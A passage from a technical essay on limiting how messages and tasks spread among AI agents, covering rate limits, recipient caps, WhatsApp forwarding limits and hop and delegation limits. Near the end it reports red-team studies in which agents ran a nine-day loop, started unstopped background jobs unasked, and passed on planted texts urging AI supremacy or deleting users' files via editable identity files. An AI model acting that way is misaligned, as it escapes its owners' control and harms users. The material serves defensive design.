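A limiter for agents can count messages, new recipients or tool calls, but each count misses something. A message count treats a long exchange with one colleague like a mailing to strangers, and counts an email to 50 people as one message. A count of new recipients is closest to what drives an outbreak, but it misses repeated messages to the same people, such as most of those from the OpenClaw agent. A count of tool calls also covers actions that have no recipient, such as deleting files, but a single call can reach many people. Wati, which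 connects businesses and their agents to WhatsApp, lets an agent message up to 1,000 contacts in one call.

Running two or three counters side by side adds little overhead. The definition of "new" needs more thought, because it determines how often the limit interrupts legitimate work. Wong, Bielski and colleagues compared several limiters on real network traffic in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (2005) and found far fewer errors when the limiter used DNS, the system that translates names into numeric addresses. Normal software usually looks up a name before it connects, while a worm that scans at random makes up numeric addresses. A similar distinction might work for agents. A harness could let an agent reply freely to people who wrote first, count messages to people named in its task against the limit, and count messages to addresses it found or invented more heavily.

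The operator must also decide whether to count each agent's actions separately or add together those of all an owner's agents. HP's throttle could run on a gateway serving many machines, where it kept a separate list and queue for each one. Separate counts identify the faulty machine, but the total grows with the number of machines, so ten agents allowed 20 new recipients a day each can reach 200. A shared allowance caps the total, but one faulty agent may use it up and stop the rest. Using both kinds of limit avoids most of these problems. TrekMail, a mail provider, allows 1,000 recipients a day per mailbox on its Starter plan and 6,000 per customer account, and counts a message to three people as three recipients.

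A shared allowance is harder to enforce when the agents run in several data centres, each with its own limiter. In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) designed cloud-service limiters that coordinate to enforce a single global limit.

### Fixed windows and token buckets

A limit of 50 new recipients a day can be counted in different ways. A fixed window resets the count at a set time, such as midnight, so an agent could contact 100 new people in two minutes, 50 just before the reset and 50 just after. A sliding window always counts the past 24 hours, so the agent cannot contact more than 50 in any 24-hour period, though it can still contact all 50 in the first minute.

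A token bucket limits bursts and the long-run rate separately. Suppose the bucket holds up to ten tokens and gains two an hour, and contacting a new recipient uses one. An agent that was idle overnight can invite ten new people to a meeting at 9:00, but an eleventh has to wait until 9:30. By 17:00 it can have contacted at most 26 people, the first ten plus two for each of the eight hours. The maximum over any period is the bucket size plus the refill rate times the length of the period, or 58 for a full day. The credit in HP's email patent works similarly, except that it refills only while the sender is silent.

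If 5 percent of recipients adopt what they receive, an affected agent brings R to 1 when it contacts its twentieth new recipient. That can happen within a minute under the sliding window, but takes five hours under the token bucket, even if the bucket was full at the start.

### What happens at the limit

Once an agent reaches its limit, the software can delay the next message, refuse it, ask a person or shut the agent off. Several of these responses work well in sequence. In *Delaying messages for 5 minutes?* (2011), a thread on the Exim mailing list, a mail administrator described a two-stage rule for accounts with stolen passwords. If a sender reached about 40 recipients in ten minutes, the server treated the sender as suspect and delayed their mail. If the rate kept climbing past a second threshold, the server froze the messages. This stopped stolen accounts from sending mail while delaying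 busy legitimate senders by a few minutes.

Nylas, which provides email accounts for agents, also delays messages before it starts refusing them. When a customer's agents together exceed five send requests a second, Nylas queues the extra messages, usually for seconds and never for more than 90. The customer can delete a message while it is in the queue. If the queue fills up, Nylas refuses further messages. The queue smooths out bursts, but 90 seconds is too short for a person to notice a problem and step in.

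One drawback of refusing an agent's message is that the error goes back to the model, which may try again or look for another way to send it. Wati reports that the failure it sees most often is an agent that treats every rejection as the same error and retries blindly, which can prolong a temporary block. HP's throttle counted each retry as a new attempt, so a program that kept retrying reached the full stop sooner. A harness could similarly suspend an agent that keeps trying after a refusal.

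For the company agent with the wrong price notice, the alarm matters more than the daily limit, which only delays the mailing. With a limit of 20 new recipients a day, the queue would hold hundreds of messages within minutes, when only 20 customers had received the notice. An alarm that also suspends the agent when 40 messages are waiting would end the incident with only those 20 customers affected.

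### The quotas that services set today

Most agents already work under some quota because the services they send through impose one. The table also includes *What are the rate limits?* from AgentMail, a second company that provides mailboxes for agents. The Gmail figure comes from Nylas and the WhatsApp figures from Wati.

| Service | What it counts | Ceiling | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nylas, free plan | Emails | 20 a day | One agent account |
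| Nylas, Pro plan | Emails | 50,000 a month, then extra charges; no daily cap | All the customer's agents |
| AgentMail, agent that signed itself up | Emails | 10 a day, only to the person it named at sign-up | One agent |
| AgentMail, free plan | Emails | 100 a day | All inboxes on the plan |
| Gmail | Messages | 2,000 a day | One user account |
| WhatsApp Business | People the business messages first | 250 in any 24 hours at first, then 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and no limit | All the business's phone numbers |

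Few of these limits are low enough to contain an outbreak, because most of them serve other purposes. At an adoption probability of 5 percent, a limit of 20 new recipients a day lets R reach 1 within a day, and WhatsApp's lowest tier allows an R of 12.5.

Some quotas exist to recover costs or protect capacity. AgentMail says its request limit keeps one runaway client from slowing the service for others. On Nylas's Pro plan, an agent that exceeds the monthly allowance can keep sending, and the customer pays from $0.80 per 1,000 extra emails, so 10,000 unwanted emails would add about $8 to the bill. The cheaper Essentials plan has a hard limit of 10,000 emails a month, but an agent sending five a second could use them all in 33 minutes. Nylas allows up to 50 recipients per message, so those emails could reach half a million people.

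Other quotas protect recipients from spam, and these tend to rise with a good record. WhatsApp raises a business's limit from 250 recipients to 2,000 if the business verifies its identity, or if it delivers 2,000 messages to different people within 30 days using well-rated templates. This makes sense for stopping spammers, who seldom have a good record. But an agent can go wrong at any business, and at the most trusted ones it can message the most people before reaching the limit. Speed limits do not compensate, because at WhatsApp's standard maximum of 80 messages a second, an agent could reach 250 recipients in about three seconds.

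Nylas also blocks all sending from a customer's email domain if too many messages bounce or too many recipients report spam over 24 hours. It advises customers to keep bounces under 2 percent. A rule like this could have stopped the AI Village agents that emailed charities at mostly invented addresses. The rule works more slowly against wrong messages sent to real addresses, partly because Gmail and some other large providers do not pass on spam complaints.

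Quotas meant for containment are rarer, and operators mostly have to set them themselves. In its advice on controlling autonomous agents, Nylas calls a runaway loop the most harmful failure and tells customers to cap daily sending before anything else. In its example, an agent can send up to 200 emails a day and 50 an hour. Nylas enforces the daily cap, but the customer's own code has to enforce the hourly one because Nylas doesn't offer it. The sample code keeps the hourly count in memory, so a restart would reset it to zero.

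AgentMail's rule for agents that sign themselves up is the strictest in the table. Until a person verifies the account, the agent can email only that person, so it cannot use the account to reach strangers. In June 2026, Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits* allowed each free account 200 emails a day, but Nylas has since cut that to 20.

### Slow spread, useful bursts and many agents

A rate limit does not stop an agent that stays below it. Two AI Village agents together sent 35 emails on the first day of their kindness campaign, and a cap of 20 a day on each agent would have blocked only four of them. The agents' normal pace was slow, and they were not trying to avoid notice.

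A lower threshold catches slower spread but also interrupts more useful work, because normal traffic comes in bursts. Sekar, Xie and colleagues measured this on 1,133 machines in a university department in *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*. A healthy machine might contact many others within a few seconds, but it seldom kept that up, so the number of different machines it had contacted grew more and more slowly as the period lengthened. A worm keeps reaching new machines at the same pace, so it is easier to tell apart from normal traffic over minutes than over seconds.

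Their remedy was to apply several windows at once, each with its own threshold. To catch a worm that contacts one machine every ten seconds, a single 20-second window has to flag any machine that contacts more than two others. On the department's traffic, that produced an alarm about every three seconds. Several windows, ranging from 10 to 500 seconds, could catch the same worm with an alarm about every four minutes. Sekar and colleagues then simulated a worm that made one attempt every two seconds, with administrators isolating infected machines within minutes of detection. After 1,000 seconds, the worm had infected 10 percent of vulnerable machines when rate limits used several windows, about 30 percent when they used one, and about 60 percent with isolation alone.

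An agent might be limited to 15 new recipients an hour, 30 a day and 60 a week. The hourly limit leaves room for a burst, such as inviting a new project team, and the weekly limit catches an agent that writes to 20 new people every day. But the finding that uninfected senders slow down over time comes from people's computers in 2003. An agent hired to find customers may contact new people at a steady rate all week, which makes it look like a worm by this measure. Such an agent needs a separate limit or a person to approve its new contacts.

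Limits are also less effective when one owner runs many agents. AgentMail advises high-volume customers to send ten emails from each of 100 inboxes instead of 1,000 from one, so that more emails arrive and mail providers do not throttle any single address. AgentMail's own quota covers the whole plan, so spreading the mail out does not raise it. But a receiving provider that counts emails per address sees 100 senders with ten emails each, and no sender looks unusual.

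In October 2025, Meta closed a similar gap in WhatsApp by starting to count new recipients across all of a business's phone numbers. This works as long as the service can link accounts that belong to the same owner. An owner whose agents use email, WhatsApp and a team chat has a separate allowance on each, and only the owner's harness can count new recipients across all three.

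## Recipient caps: limiting how many people or agents one action reaches

A recipient cap depends on an accurate count of recipients. An agent with a cap of ten can reach thousands of people by emailing a mailing list, because the list is a single address. Software therefore has to find out who receives mail sent to an address before it counts the recipients.

### Counting readers instead of addresses

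Common email systems mostly count addresses. Google's *Set max recipients for outgoing Gmail messages* describes a rule that lets an administrator cap recipients by counting the "@" signs in a message's recipients header. To set a cap of ten, the administrator enters 11, and Gmail rejects any message with 11 or more "@" signs. This rule counts a mailing list as one recipient, however many members it has, because the list's address has only one "@".

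Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service for organisations, lets administrators cap the number of recipients per message at anywhere from one to 1,000. In replies to readers of *Customizable Tenant-level Recipient Limits* (2020), Microsoft confirms that a group in the organisation's shared address book counts as one recipient. Such a group can have up to 100,000 members, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits*. An older Microsoft guide, *Bulk E-Mail and Daily Recipient Rate Limits*, recommends groups as the best way to avoid exceeding the daily quota. Microsoft presents the cap as a defence against spam from hijacked accounts, much of which goes to outsiders who are on no internal list. But an agent can just as easily send a mistaken message to the all-staff list, which the cap counts as one recipient.

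To count readers, the harness or the mail server has to expand each address:

1. Collect every address in the "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" fields.
2. Look up each one in the directory and replace any list with its members.
3. Do the same for members that are themselves lists, and skip lists already opened, in case two lists contain each other.
4. Remove duplicates and count the people and agents that remain.
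5. If a list's members are unknown, treat the message as over the cap.

Suppose an agent writes to two colleagues and copies a project list whose members are seven people and the engineering department's list, which has 300 members. The message has three addresses and up to 309 readers. Software that expanded only the project list would count ten recipients and let the message through under a cap of ten.

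The fifth step matters most for lists at other organisations, whose members a company's own directory does not show. Even for internal lists, the count can change between messages, as Microsoft found with meeting invitations. An invitation to a list of 2,000 people counts as one recipient, but each person who responds becomes a separate recipient. If the organiser then changes the date, the update goes to the list and to each of those people, and the ordinary cap could block it. Microsoft therefore gave invitations a separate, fixed cap of 2,500. An agent with calendar access may be able to reach many more people than its email cap suggests.

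An organisation-wide cap can also fail to cover some mailboxes. In Exchange Online, a cap set on an individual mailbox overrides the organisation-wide cap, even a stricter one. A mailbox capped at 50 recipients stays at 50 after an administrator sets a cap of 10 for everyone.

Large email lists can also restrict incoming messages themselves. Exchange Online requires any list with 5,000 or more members to have either approved senders or a moderator who approves each message. Petri, an IT news site, offers a script that counts the members of every list and turns on moderation for those with more than 1,000. These restrictions apply to every sender, including an agent whose operator set no cap.

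A post in a group channel should count as reaching everyone who is a member when the agent posts, although people who join later may read it too. A public post has no membership to count, so the simplest rule is to treat it as over any cap.

Everyone who reads a wrong price notice may act on it, but only readers who might pass it on contribute to chain spread. In a channel with 200 people and 30 agents, a single post has an R of 1.5 from the agents alone if 5 percent of them adopt it. An operator could reasonably set one cap for all readers and a much lower one for agents.

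Sample code from Nylas, the email provider for agents, checks every "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" address against a list of approved domains before sending. This blocks invented outside addresses, but an all-staff list on the company's own domain would pass. For replies, Nylas recommends a stricter method in which the code takes the recipient from the message being answered and the agent writes only the body. An instruction planted in the email then cannot add recipients.

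### Splitting one send into many

An agent can split a large mailing into messages that each stay under the cap, as in the wrong price notice example. NCU, a university, lists the standard Microsoft 365 limits as 500 recipients per message, 30 messages a minute and 10,000 recipients a day. Within those limits, an agent could reach the daily maximum in 40 seconds by sending 20 messages.

Recipient caps on messaging apps rely on people finding it tedious to split a mailing into smaller batches. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018), a theoretical study of such caps, notes that users could send to further recipients one at a time but would find it much more burdensome. An agent can do this in a loop, so a cap that worked well on people may restrict agents much less unless something also limits the total sent.

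A rate limit is one way to stop an agent from getting around a recipient cap by sending more messages. Another is to add up the recipients of all messages with the same text, but this misses an agent that words each message differently. A cap on the total recipients for each task is harder to get around. If the cap is 50, the agent can reach no more than 50 recipients whether it sends one email or 50, provided that any subagents count toward the same cap.

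When a message exceeds the recipient cap, Gmail and Exchange Online reject it for all recipients, so a person can still correct it before anyone receives it. An agent that retries, however, may split the list across several messages. Counting the rejected message's recipients against the task's allowance would prevent this.

### Deletions, permissions and forwarding rules

A bulk action on files or accounts needs the same expansion. A command to delete one folder may remove 4,000 files. The harness can list everything the command would affect and, if the count is within the cap, delete only the listed items. Running the original command instead would also delete any files added since the count. As with email, an agent can get around a cap on each action by deleting items one at a time, so the harness also needs to limit total deletions per task or over a period of time. Exchange Online, for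 example, caps how many mobile devices an administrator can delete in a month.

The reach of a permission change is the number of files shared multiplied by the number of people who gain access. If an agent shares a folder of 400 files with a list of 50 people, it creates 20,000 new combinations of a person and a file. A cap that counted the folder and the list as one item each would miss nearly all of them.

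An action's reach is harder to count when it creates a setting that keeps working after the agent has finished. Creating a rule that forwards incoming mail is a single action, but the rule sends out every later message. Exchange Online allows at most ten recipients in such a rule and does not apply a rule with more. A mailbox that receives 100 emails a day would still send 1,000 copies a day to those ten. Because a recipient cap limits only how many people the rule reaches, an operator who worries about volume has to restrict the agent's access to the setting itself.

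### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The best-studied recipient cap is WhatsApp's limit on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, which applies to people rather than AI agents. In 2018, critics blamed the app for spreading rumours that led to mob killings in India, and the company then lowered the limit in steps. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced the first test and, in a later update, the worldwide limit of five chats. Fortune (2018) reports a limit of 20 chats for the test outside India.

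| Date | Chats per forward | Most people reached, in groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | 65,280 |
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India | 5,100, or 1,275 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 | 1,275 |
| April 2020 | 5, or 1 if already forwarded many times | 1,275, or 255 |

The starting figure of 256 comes from researchers, but Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* says users could previously forward to everyone in their address book. The last column multiplies the number of chats by 255, the number of other members in a full group when groups were limited to 256 people. WhatsApp's cap counts a group as one chat, so a message forwarded to five chats can reach five people or more than a thousand.

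In April 2020, WhatsApp wrote that its earlier limits had reduced forwards worldwide by 25 percent. Later that month, a spokesperson said that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70 percent since the one-chat limit, according to 9to5Google's *WhatsApp limits message forwarding to prevent spread of COVID-19 misinformation*.

Both figures count messages sent, and neither measures how many people were reached or what share of the messages were false. The 70 percent drop is also close to what the rule would produce automatically, since the count would fall by 80 percent if everyone who used to forward such a message to five chats now forwarded it to one. The count would also miss any message that someone copied and sent as new, even though it would still reach people.

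The cause is also uncertain, because WhatsApp had no comparison group that kept the old limit. In India, it removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos when it introduced the limit of five. It introduced the one-chat limit early in the pandemic, after what it called a significant increase in forwarding, and some of that increase might have subsided anyway.

### The 2019 simulation

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the caps in a simulation built from real groups. They joined public political groups and recorded posts from 414 in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after it. Members who belonged to more than one group linked the groups into a network.

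Each simulated user was in one of three states. Susceptible users had not seen the message, exposed users had seen it in a group but not shared it, and infected users had shared it. The simulation started with one infected user, who forwarded the message to a limited number of groups. This exposed everyone in those groups, and some of them forwarded it in turn. Melo and Vieira's team compared limits of five, 20 and 256 groups, and varied how readily users shared.

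In the experiments, the lower limits slowed the message tenfold, however readily people shared it. According to the paper's conclusion, a limit of five can delay spread up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. Spread that took one hour under the old limit would then take between ten hours and about four days.

But the limit of five did not stop messages that people shared readily. In the basic version, this is partly because infected users never lose interest, so a cap can do little except delay the spread. The team therefore added a lifetime, after which the message died out. With the limit of five, a message that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of users in all three countries, and one that lasted 150 steps usually infected nearly everyone.

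Large groups explain much of this. Five groups of 100 people make 500 recipients, so R is above 1 if more than one recipient in 500 forwards the message to five more such groups. In a version with timings taken from real posts, 60 percent of Indian users saw the message within 200 minutes, while in Indonesia it took over two weeks to infect 80 percent. A delay helps only if somebody acts during it, and the researchers suggested restricting forwarding of a suspect message early, while many people have seen it but few have passed it on.

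The simulation covered only public political groups, which connect strangers and carry a lot of misinformation. A cap may work better among families and friends, where most WhatsApp conversations happen.

### Evidence since 2019

Later studies broadly agree with the simulation, but none compares the same groups with and without a cap. Poynter (2019) reported that the circulation of old and misleading images of naked students in Brazil rose 950 percent within 24 hours while the limit of five was already in force. Fabrício Benevenuto, who worked on the simulation, told Poynter that the limits can have some effect, but public political groups form a network through which misinformation spreads quickly.

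*Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024) tracked more than 760,000 messages in 1,600 Indian groups. The messages that reached the most people differed from the rest more in how many times they were forwarded in succession than in how many groups they reached at once. Most studies of public platforms such as Twitter find the opposite. The paper attributes the difference to WhatsApp's cap on forwarding. If so, the cap limits each forward, but messages still travel far through longer chains. However, the paper has no data from before the cap was introduced in 2018, so private groups may always have worked this way.

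Another weakness is that a cap on each sender does not limit what many senders achieve together, whether they are people or one owner's agents. *From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023. Coordinated accounts were still spreading news and images widely, and some organised attacks and protests against the election result.

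### How a cap affects accuracy

A cap on recipients can make the messages people receive more accurate, even when it fails to stop a message from spreading. Jackson and colleagues model a claim that passes from person to person and sometimes flips between true and false on the way. Claims that have passed through more people have had more chances to flip. A cap reduces the number of messages everyone gets, but it reduces these claims most, so a larger share of the remaining messages is accurate.

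They calculate the cap below which true messages outnumber false ones on average, whichever way the truth lies:

cap = (1 − 2m) ÷ (p × (1 − m − n))

Here p is the chance that a recipient passes the message on, m is the larger of the two flip rates and n is the smaller. If p is 0.2 and the flip rates are 10 and 3 percent, the cap is 4.6 recipients, which multiplied by p gives an R of 0.92. In this model, whenever the two flip rates differ, the cap that protects accuracy is stricter than the one that keeps R at 1. It is much stricter if they differ widely; with flip rates of 40 and 0 percent, for example, R would have to stay below 0.33. If the rates are equal, true messages outnumber false ones without any cap.

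The cap becomes restrictive for agents that pass on most of what they receive. It falls to about one recipient when p is 0.9 and below one when p is closer to 1, so some agents could not forward anything. The AI Village's false claims about Heifer are an example of the kind of error the model describes.

### Caps that tighten with a message's history

WhatsApp's 2020 rule, unlike a fixed cap, depends on how far a message has already travelled. Messages forwarded through a long chain get a strict cap, and the rest keep a looser one. The strict cap affects few messages. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which collected chats donated by users in India and Brazil, found that about 1 percent of content carried the "forwarded many times" label, although the rule itself may have reduced that share.

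The label shows that a message has spread widely, but it is little guide to whether the message is true. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) checked 1,391 labelled messages from volunteers and found that misinformation made up over 25 percent in India, 30 percent in Indonesia and 10 percent in Colombia. The volunteers were not representative of their countries, but in these samples most messages the strict cap slowed were not misinformation.

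For agents, such a rule could stop an outbreak as well as delay it. If an agent may pass a message to only one other agent in total, R cannot exceed the adoption probability, which is below 1 unless every recipient adopts. The outbreak's reach depends on when this strict cap begins. The table assumes an adoption probability of 0.69, the high value used earlier, and a cap of five recipients that later drops to one.

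| Steps with a cap of five before it drops to one | Expected outbreak |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 12 agents |
| 2 | About 43 agents |
| 3 | About 150 agents |
| 5 | About 1,800 agents |
| Never drops | Can keep growing |

WhatsApp's threshold of five forwards would come late for agents that adopt so readily. The calculation also requires a cap on the total number of readers over the message's life. But WhatsApp's rule only limits users to forwarding to one chat at a time. That chat can be a large group, and users can forward the message again.

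Software needs a record of the message's history to apply such a rule. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, and according to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message carries a hidden counter that rises with every forward. The counter protects earlier senders' privacy because it does not record who they were.

Copies of a message can also easily lose the label WhatsApp puts on content forwarded many times. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) looked for copies of the same content in about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups. Where some copies had the label, 59 percent of the duplicated content lacked it. The paper concludes that users can easily get around WhatsApp's forwarding limits.

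Agents would lose the count more often because they rarely forward a message unchanged. They summarise it, quote part of it, or act on it and report the result, and a mail server would treat each of these as a new message. The harness would have to attach the count where the model cannot edit it, and give each outgoing message the highest count among the messages the agent drew on. It would also have to preserve the count across email, chat and delegated tasks, and the recipient's harness would have to accept it.

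An agent that reads 200 messages a day will soon read one with a high count. If its outgoing messages inherit counts from everything in its working memory, the strict cap will then apply to all its mail. Starting a fresh session for each task would limit this. Otherwise the harness has to estimate which messages influenced a reply, and some estimates will be wrong.

### Reply-all storms

A mail service can avoid some of these problems by keeping the history itself. In a reply-all storm, someone writes to a very large list, a few members reply to everyone, and others reply to everyone to ask them to stop. Each person might send only one message, so limiting individual senders does not help. Exchange Online counts the replies in the whole conversation.

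Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online* (2020) describes a block triggered by ten reply-alls to more than 5,000 recipients within an hour. The service then rejected further reply-alls on that thread for four hours and notified their senders. Microsoft later lowered the default threshold to 2,500 recipients and lengthened the block to six hours (*Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings*, 2021). Administrators can set the trigger anywhere from two to 20 reply-alls and from 1,000 to 5,000 recipients. Microsoft said the feature had reduced the impact of storms among its own staff but gave no figures.

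The default settings still allow ten replies to 2,500 people, or 25,000 deliveries, before the block begins. Lower thresholds would interrupt ordinary work. When a customer asked for a minimum of 250 recipients, Microsoft replied under *New Reply-all Storm Protection Report, Settings UI, and Alert Policy* (2022) that most legitimate conversations happen on lists of 500 people or fewer. False alarms on those lists would cancel out the benefit, and customers would switch the feature off.

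Agents that answer one another automatically could cause the same kind of storm on a much smaller list. If 40 agents share a channel and each replies once to every post from the others, one post produces 39 replies, and those replies produce more than 1,500 in the next round. Exchange Online's protection would never trigger on an email list of that size. An operator could count replies per conversation in the same way and set the threshold by the number of agents present, but nobody has published figures on normal traffic between agents comparable to the ones Microsoft had for people.

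## Limits on how many times something may be passed on

A hop limit caps how many times agents may pass on a message or task. If the count is kept at every handoff, the limit eventually stops the chain, even if every recipient tries to pass the message on. Rate limits and recipient caps can't guarantee that on their own. Networks and mail servers have used hop counters for decades, but these are harder to apply to agents, because agents mostly write new messages instead of forwarding old ones, and each new message starts a new count.

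### Counters on packets and email

Every packet of data on the internet carries a number that often starts at 64. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. If faulty settings make two routers send a packet back and forth, it soon disappears instead of circulating forever.

Each email server that handles a message adds a "Received" line to its header, so the number of lines rises each time the message is passed on. A server that finds too many of these lines treats the message as caught in a loop and rejects it. The internet's mail standard advises a threshold of at least 100 lines, though many servers use a lower one.

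Both counters work because the machines pass on the same item. They don't catch two out-of-office programs that answer each other, since each answer is a new message without the earlier "Received" lines. To guard against such loops, mail software labels automatic replies, and other programs are supposed to leave labelled messages unanswered. A well-designed program also answers the same sender only once every few days. Agents resemble out-of-office programs more than routers, so these defences are a better model for them than a hop count.

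### How many recipients a few hops allow

Suppose each recipient passes a message to f others who have not seen it, and the rules allow h hops, counting the first send as one. The total number of recipients is

f + f² + … + f^h

If each agent passes a message to five new recipients and the limit is three hops, the message reaches 5 recipients on the first hop, 25 on the second and 125 on the third, for a total of 155.

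| Fan-out | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 3,905 |
| 20 | 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 3,368,420 |

Email's threshold of 100 hops does no harm when a single copy of a message loops. But if every recipient forwarded the message to two new people, by the 32nd hop it would have reached more people than are alive. A hop limit for agents has to be far lower, probably two or three.

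These totals are worst cases, because some recipients ignore a message. If the adoption probability is 0.69, the high value used earlier, a message with a fan-out of five and a limit of three hops reaches about 82 recipients on average. If the probability is 0.05, it reaches 6.6, and removing the hop limit would raise that only to 6.7, because R is 0.25 and the spread dies out anyway. A hop limit is therefore most useful when the other limits have failed to keep R below 1.

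The fan-out in the formula is the total number of recipients an agent sends the message to, across all sends. If each agent writes to five recipients today and five more tomorrow, the fan-out is ten, and three hops allow 1,110 recipients instead of 155 with a fan-out of five. A hop limit therefore bounds the spread only if each agent's total number of recipients is also capped.

### Turn, depth and concurrency limits in agent software

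Current agent software counts turns in a conversation, levels of delegation and active agents, but rarely how many times a message has been passed on.

In OpenClaw, one agent can message another and the two can then take turns replying. OpenClaw ends the exchange after five turns by default. Five was also the highest setting in February 2026, but by June owners could raise the limit to 20. The receiving agent can also end the exchange early by sending a specific reply, though this depends on the model producing it.

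Other limits apply when an agent splits up a task and creates sub-agents, which may create their own. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives the default limits on the depth of nesting and the number of sub-agents. Docker's software for running teams of agents also caps depth and rejects cycles, so if agent A delegates to agent B, B cannot delegate back to A within the same chain.

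| Software | What it limits | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Turns between two agents after a message | 5 |
| OpenClaw | Levels of sub-agents below the main agent | 5, also the maximum |
| OpenClaw | Active sub-agents per agent | 5, adjustable from 1 to 20 |
| OpenClaw | Sub-agents running at once | 8 |
| Docker | Levels of delegation | 10, with no cycles |
| Claude Code | Levels of delegation | 5 |

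A depth limit works even when agents reword the task at every level. OpenClaw records each sub-agent's place in the tree with its session, outside the task text, and doesn't give sub-agents at the lowest level the tool for creating more. But the limit still permits a large tree. If each agent above the lowest level creates five sub-agents, five levels of sub-agents total 3,905 (see the fan-out table).

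The concurrency limit slows the growth of that tree. If each sub-agent worked for ten minutes and eight ran at a time, all 3,905 would take more than three days. Like a rate limit, this gives a person time to step in, and cancelling an agent in OpenClaw also cancels the sub-agents below it. However, the concurrency limit does not cap the total, and the limit of five per agent covers only active sub-agents, so an agent can replace each one that finishes.

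Claude Code also lets separate sessions on a user's computer message each other, even without a request from the user. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* lists no turn or hop limit for these messages. The receiving session limits how fast it accepts messages from each sender, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 for the model to read. Anthropic says a loop between two sessions therefore stops on its own. That is plausible for a fast loop, but a slow exchange in which every message differs would pass the check for repeats and might stay under the rate limit.

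### An exchange that ran for nine days

Two agents had such a slow exchange in *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). The team ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, gave them email, file storage and accounts on the chat service Discord, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The aim was to find out what could go wrong, so the study gives no failure rates.

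One of the researchers, who did not own the agents, made four attempts to trap them in a loop:

1. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. It checked for about three minutes and stopped.
2. The researcher then had Ash update a file and monitor the same file. Ash started two background programs that had no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
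3. At the researcher's request, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own posts for those of a copy of itself, and the exchange ended after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

The fourth exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for messages from Ash.

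The exchange averaged about 280 tokens an hour, or roughly 200 words. A rate limit strict enough to catch that would also block most useful work. A recipient cap would not have helped, since each agent was answering only one other agent. A filter for repeats would have found none.

A limit of five turns would have ended the exchange almost at once. OpenClaw had a turn limit at about that time, but it applies only to messages sent with OpenClaw's own tool, and Ash and Flux were posting on Discord. To limit those posts, the chat server or each agent's harness would have to count consecutive posts by agents and block further ones until a person joined in. A deadline for the task would also have ended the exchange, which went on for more than a week before the owner intervened. A scheduled job like the one Flux had created needs its own time limit, because stopping the conversation does not remove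 it.

Counting only consecutive posts by agents would also help avoid false alarms. Before the experiment, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. With this method, however, anyone who can post in the channel can restart the count.

The harness has to enforce the end of a conversation because an agent may be unable to. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute the channel and answered whenever someone new addressed it.

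### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

Ash and Flux kept talking because a person had told them to. *Mind Viruses*, by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested whether an agent could persuade others to pass on an idea. A second language model repeatedly rewrote candidate texts, and the researchers kept the ones that spread best. The results therefore show what a deliberate effort can achieve, but they don't measure how often ideas spread by accident.

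The first test had a team of six agents work on a shared coding project. The researchers put an idea into one agent's instructions and allowed that agent only to message its teammates. Some ideas were mostly benign, such as concern for whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers counted a teammate as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea when the test ended.

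The team had two layouts. In the fully connected layout, the first agent could message all five others. In the two-hop layout, it could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the ideas in the two-hop layout, mainly because the agent in the middle often failed to pass them on, though in some trials it did. Part of the difference may be because the researchers had selected the texts for success in the fully connected team.

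The benign ideas generally spread among agents using every model tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

The second test was a chain, meant to represent a large network of agents that meet briefly. An infected agent met a new one, each had ten turns, and the software then erased their conversation. Only their files remained, so an idea could reach the next agent only through a file. The researchers tested both ideas and instructions to carry out actions, which ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

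The action texts passed through five hops with little loss. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant, so the spread would not have stopped on its own. A limit of two or three hops would have stopped it if the hop count had stayed intact as the texts were passed on.

Persistence depended mostly on each agent's identity file, which described its character and goals. The software loaded this file into the model's instructions at every start, and the agent could edit it.

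| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Meetings in which it infected the next agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% |

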